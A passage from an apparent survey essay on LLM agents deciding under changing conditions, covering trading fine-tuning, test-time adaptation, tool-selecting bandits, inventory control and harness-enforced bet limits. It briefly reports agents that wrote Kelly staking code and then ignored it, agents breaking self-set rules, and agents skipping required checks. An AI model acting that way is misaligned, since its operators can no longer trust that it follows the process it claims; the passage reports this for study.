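Combining examples with reinforcement learning worked better than using either alone. But the training data came from both before and after the test period, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a new regime. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model favours buying because they trained it mostly on large companies in a rising market. They don't compare its results with buy-and-hold. Even the best Sharpe ratio, 2.72 on Nvidia (1.88 in the paper's text), gives a t-statistic of only about 1.4 over three months.

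GPT-4.1 beat o3-mini and o4-mini, which had more training in step-by-step reasoning. Xiao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had made the reasoning models less suited to finance. Their result fits that explanation, but three months of related share prices are too little evidence to establish it.

### Textbooks and a falling market

Pan and Liew (2026), in *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, avoided noisy rewards by training on multiple-choice questions. They generated 1,000 questions from ten finance textbooks and 400 from S&P 500 data. Three models checked the answers, and human experts settled the disputed ones. GPT-4o then expanded each answer into four steps: describe the market, define the decision, compare the options, and set out a trading plan.

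In the first set of questions, 77% of the correct answers were A or B, an imbalance that a model could exploit. Pan and Liew therefore included every order of the four options and varied the settings of technical indicators, which turned 980 training questions into about 27,800 examples. When they kept this variation but removed the four-step reasoning, the model learned to give the same answer every time.

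The full training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on new questions from 57.6% to 82.4%. Pan and Liew then had the model trade through 150 simulated 25-day periods, 50 each from rising, falling and mixed markets. Each day it chose one of nine positions, from a large bet on falling prices to a large bet on rising ones. The table shows average returns and the average position as a multiple of the agent's capital.

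| Model | Rising | Falling | Mixed | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 24.6% | −4.9% | −1.0% | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 43.7% | −21.7% | 0.9% | 1.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.8% | −14.5% | 0.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.3% | 14.6% | 0.3% | 0.82 |

Training raised the overall return from 6.2% to 7.6% before trading costs, but much of the gain came from taking larger positions. Increasing every original position by 53% would have raised the return in rising markets to about 38% without better judgement, and deepened the loss in falling markets to only about 7.5%. The actual loss in falling markets was much larger, so training probably also made the model more inclined to bet on rising prices.

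Pan and Liew note that accuracy and returns rose together across three versions of their training, but the untrained model had the lowest accuracy of the four and still earned more than two of the trained versions. Answering questions about trading more accurately did not reliably lead to higher returns. Separating the results by market regime revealed this weakness, which an average over a mostly rising period would have hidden.

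### Learning from optimal decisions

The noise problem disappears if the training examples already contain the best action. Zhang and colleagues used this approach in the energy task described at the start. They calculated the optimal policy for each of 3,200 versions of the task, recorded 15 runs of each policy, and trained Llama 2 7B to continue such records. In a new version, the model read two sample runs before it acted. Fine-tuning reduced the optimality gap over fifteen steps from 43% to 15%.

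The training versions changed the machine's energy level with a probability of at least 50% per action. When Zhang and colleagues lowered that probability to between 30% and 50%, the fifteen-step gap was only 7%. They caution that these versions may simply have been easier. In another test, they trained the model on energy readings that were correct 80% of the time and tested it on readings that were correct 60%, 70% or 90%. The gap stayed at around 10% over ten steps.

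The gains therefore extended to new settings, but the rules stayed fixed within each run, so the model never had to detect a change. The gains also depended on good examples. When the sample runs came from a random policy, the model's gap over five steps rose from about 3% to 20%. In trading, nobody can calculate the optimal action in advance, and choosing it afterwards would train the model to imitate decisions based on future prices.

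### Learning during use

An agent can also keep learning after its developer has released it, either by keeping past attempts in its context or by updating its parameters. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of doing this on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. Qwen3.5-9B made 16 scored attempts at each task before it received any grades or feedback on that task. It then learned from them before moving on to the next task.

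The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The rows that use context all keep successful attempts until the available space is full.

| What changes | Code repository | Database | Average of all four environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, through GRPO | 21.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

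The coding gains are substantial. The 2.2-point advantage of using both methods over context alone is less certain, because the standard errors are 1.0 and 1.3, but adding GRPO raised the average under all four ways of managing the context. Another method of updating weights, which trains the model to imitate a version of itself that has seen the feedback, had mixed effects.

Context let agents spend less time searching for facts they had already learned, but it also led them to skip checks that a new task required. On the last database task of one run, every attempt submitted an answer without first running a query. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking and kept the time savings. The same habit would be costly in a business, where an agent might stop checking a supplier's prices because the last ten orders were correct.

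None of the environments changed its rules, and that affects which method looks best. The top-scoring memory kept the earliest successes and stopped adding new ones once it was full, so after a regime change it would contain mostly stale context. A memory that dropped the oldest successes instead, much like a sliding window, scored 47.9% without GRPO, 1.5 points lower. Protecting against change may therefore lower the score only slightly, though an agent in a market would also have to avoid saving trades that succeeded by luck.

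Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, use a form of the upper confidence bound algorithm to choose an agent's tools. At each step:

1. The language model reasons about the task. Its internal activity just before it would choose a tool becomes a list of numbers, u.
2. For each tool a, the software calculates θₐ·u + α√(uᵀAₐ⁻¹u). The first part is the tool's expected reward in this situation. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as results accumulate in Aₐ.
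3. The agent uses the tool with the highest score and receives a reward of 1 if the tool belongs to the correct solution, or 0 if it doesn't.
4. The software updates θ and A for that tool and leaves the language model unchanged.

OLIVIA had the best score in seven of eight comparisons across two small models and four sets of tool-use tasks. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, for example, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.272 to 0.366, on a scale where 1 means choosing exactly the right tools.

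OLIVIA needed immediate feedback. In a simulation, it chose the best action 98% of the time with a reward after each step, but only 36% of the time with a single reward at the end. Businesses often get feedback only at the end. The tasks also arrived in random order, so the test included no drift. OLIVIA gives every past result full weight, so it would adapt slowly after a change, like the bandit player who averages a full history. Discounting old results might fix this, but Yu, Wu and colleagues did not test it.

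### Letting an algorithm do the arithmetic

Another approach is to have a conventional algorithm do the calculations while the language model interprets the situation. The summaries that seemed to help GPT-4 explore in the bandit tests were a small example of this. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on a noisy business task, deciding how much stock to order in 1,320 simulated cases. Demand could jump, drift or follow the seasons, and some deliveries arrived late or not at all.

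The standard algorithm estimates the average and variability of demand from past sales and sets a target stock level. Suppose a shop earns $4 on each unit it sells and pays $1 to store each unit left over. It should hold enough stock to meet demand 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the time. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and orders arrive immediately, the target is about 117 units.

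| Who decides | Score with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 |
| Model estimates demand, algorithm sets the order | 0.501 |
| Algorithm recommends an order, model decides | 0.538 |

The margins of error are just under 0.02, so the last arrangement was clearly better than the model alone, but the third was not clearly better. The model detected changes in demand and missing deliveries, and it had general knowledge, such as that swimwear sells in summer. The algorithm calculated stock levels better and avoided the model's occasional error of treating noise as a trend.

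This is a real gain in changing conditions, achieved without training on similar cases. Part of it, however, reflects the weakness of the standard algorithm, which gave all past demand equal weight. A sliding window or a change detector might have captured some of the benefit without a language model, as Baek and colleagues partly acknowledge.

Results improved further when a person read the model's recommendation and made the final decision. In an experiment with 69 participants and three of the cases, this setup scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the algorithm and model without a person. When people only gave general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464.

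In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan and Hu (2026) limited the language model to asking a business owner about costs and demand and passing the answers to an algorithm, which set the ordering policy. Inventory costs were 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o made the decisions itself. Giving GPT-4o the correct figures did not improve its decisions, so its main difficulty was the calculation. Newer models calculate better, which may be why the similar arrangement in the inventory test barely beat Gemini 3 Flash alone.

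A model can also write the algorithm. In *ATLAS* (Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a one-billion-parameter model writes programs for several tasks, including a bandit whose payoffs drift. Software scores the programs, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the better one in each pair. Larger models suggest changes and control the training.

ATLAS reduced average regret on the drifting bandit by 20.7%. FunSearch, which also writes and selects programs but doesn't train the model, reduced it by 20.2%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from generating and testing programs, not from training. Both methods relied on a simulator that could score any program repeatedly under the right kind of drift. A trader has only one market history to test on, so the best of many programs may have scored well by luck.

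Several agents in KellyBench wrote Kelly staking code and then ignored it, so the harness should make sure that the agent uses the algorithm, whoever writes it.

### Limits outside the model

Agents also break rules they have set for themselves, so a limit is more reliable if the harness enforces it. The simplest such limit is a cap on the size of each bet. If the harness rejects any bet above 2% of the current bankroll, ten losses in a row cost at most about 18% of the starting bankroll. With a 20% limit, they could cost about 89%.

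A loss limit stops the agent after a set loss, but it can also stop a good agent. Suppose a bettor with a real edge makes many small bets at a fraction k of the full Kelly stake. The chance that the bankroll ever falls to a share b of its starting value is approximately

b^(2/k − 1)

If the harness stops an agent when its bankroll falls to 80% of the starting amount, it would eventually stop a full Kelly bettor 80% of the time, a half Kelly bettor 51% of the time and a quarter Kelly bettor 21% of the time. A loss limit therefore works best with small stakes, because reaching it is then better evidence that the agent has no edge.

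A limit on trading frequency reduces trading costs but does nothing to improve the choice of trades.

These calculations show what limits can prevent, but the trading studies give weaker evidence of how much limits help in practice. Raven-Agent's filters and quarter-Kelly stakes turned a loss into a gain, but on only 42 trades. Pan and Liew capped positions and let the agent stay neutral, but they didn't compare different limits. The agent could take positions of up to twice its capital, and the trained model's positions averaged 1.7 times. It lost an average of 21.7% in falling markets without breaking any rule, so a loose limit can still allow many bad decisions.

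The option to abstain also has to match what the model learned in training. In Trading-R1, "hold" means that a share's later return fell in the middle of the range, not that the evidence was too weak to justify a trade. The training labels are buy or sell in 62% of cases, whether or not anything could have predicted the price. Xiao and colleagues suggest changing the share of "hold" labels to reduce trading, but they did not test this. A harness could instead ask the model for a probability and place an order only if the apparent edge exceeds the costs and the agent's past forecasts have beaten the market's.

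### Better general models or practice with change

One view is that more capable general models will close the gap without special training. Each recent generation has raised the record on Vending-Bench 2. A written checklist brought Claude Opus 4.6's average loss in KellyBench close to zero, which suggests that models already have useful skills they don't apply unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made money on average in all three of Pan and Liew's market types with no training for the task, though it may have memorised some of the price history. General pretraining also seems to help with specialised learning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a different kind of network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations had a fifteen-step gap of 43%, compared with 15% for the fine-tuned language model.

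This view is more convincing for business than for trading. A model that reads contracts more carefully or negotiates better can earn more even if competitors improve too. In a financial market, other traders can use the same new models, and their trades will remove many of the pricing errors those models can find.

The opposing view is that models need training in environments that change. A model that practises only on tasks with fixed rules never earns a reward for abandoning a rule that used to work. Simulations could provide that practice and ease the shortage of data, since a developer can run thousands of different 25-year markets. But the agent would learn only the kinds of change its designers had thought of. Jeon and colleagues found only a small gain from training on a drifting bandit, which gives this view little support so far, although their model was very small and was learning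 to write programs, not to make the decisions itself.

An experiment could compare the two views directly. Researchers would train two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one in simulated businesses with fixed rules and the other in simulated businesses whose rules change without notice. They would then test both copies, along with a newer general model, on a kind of change absent from both copies' training.
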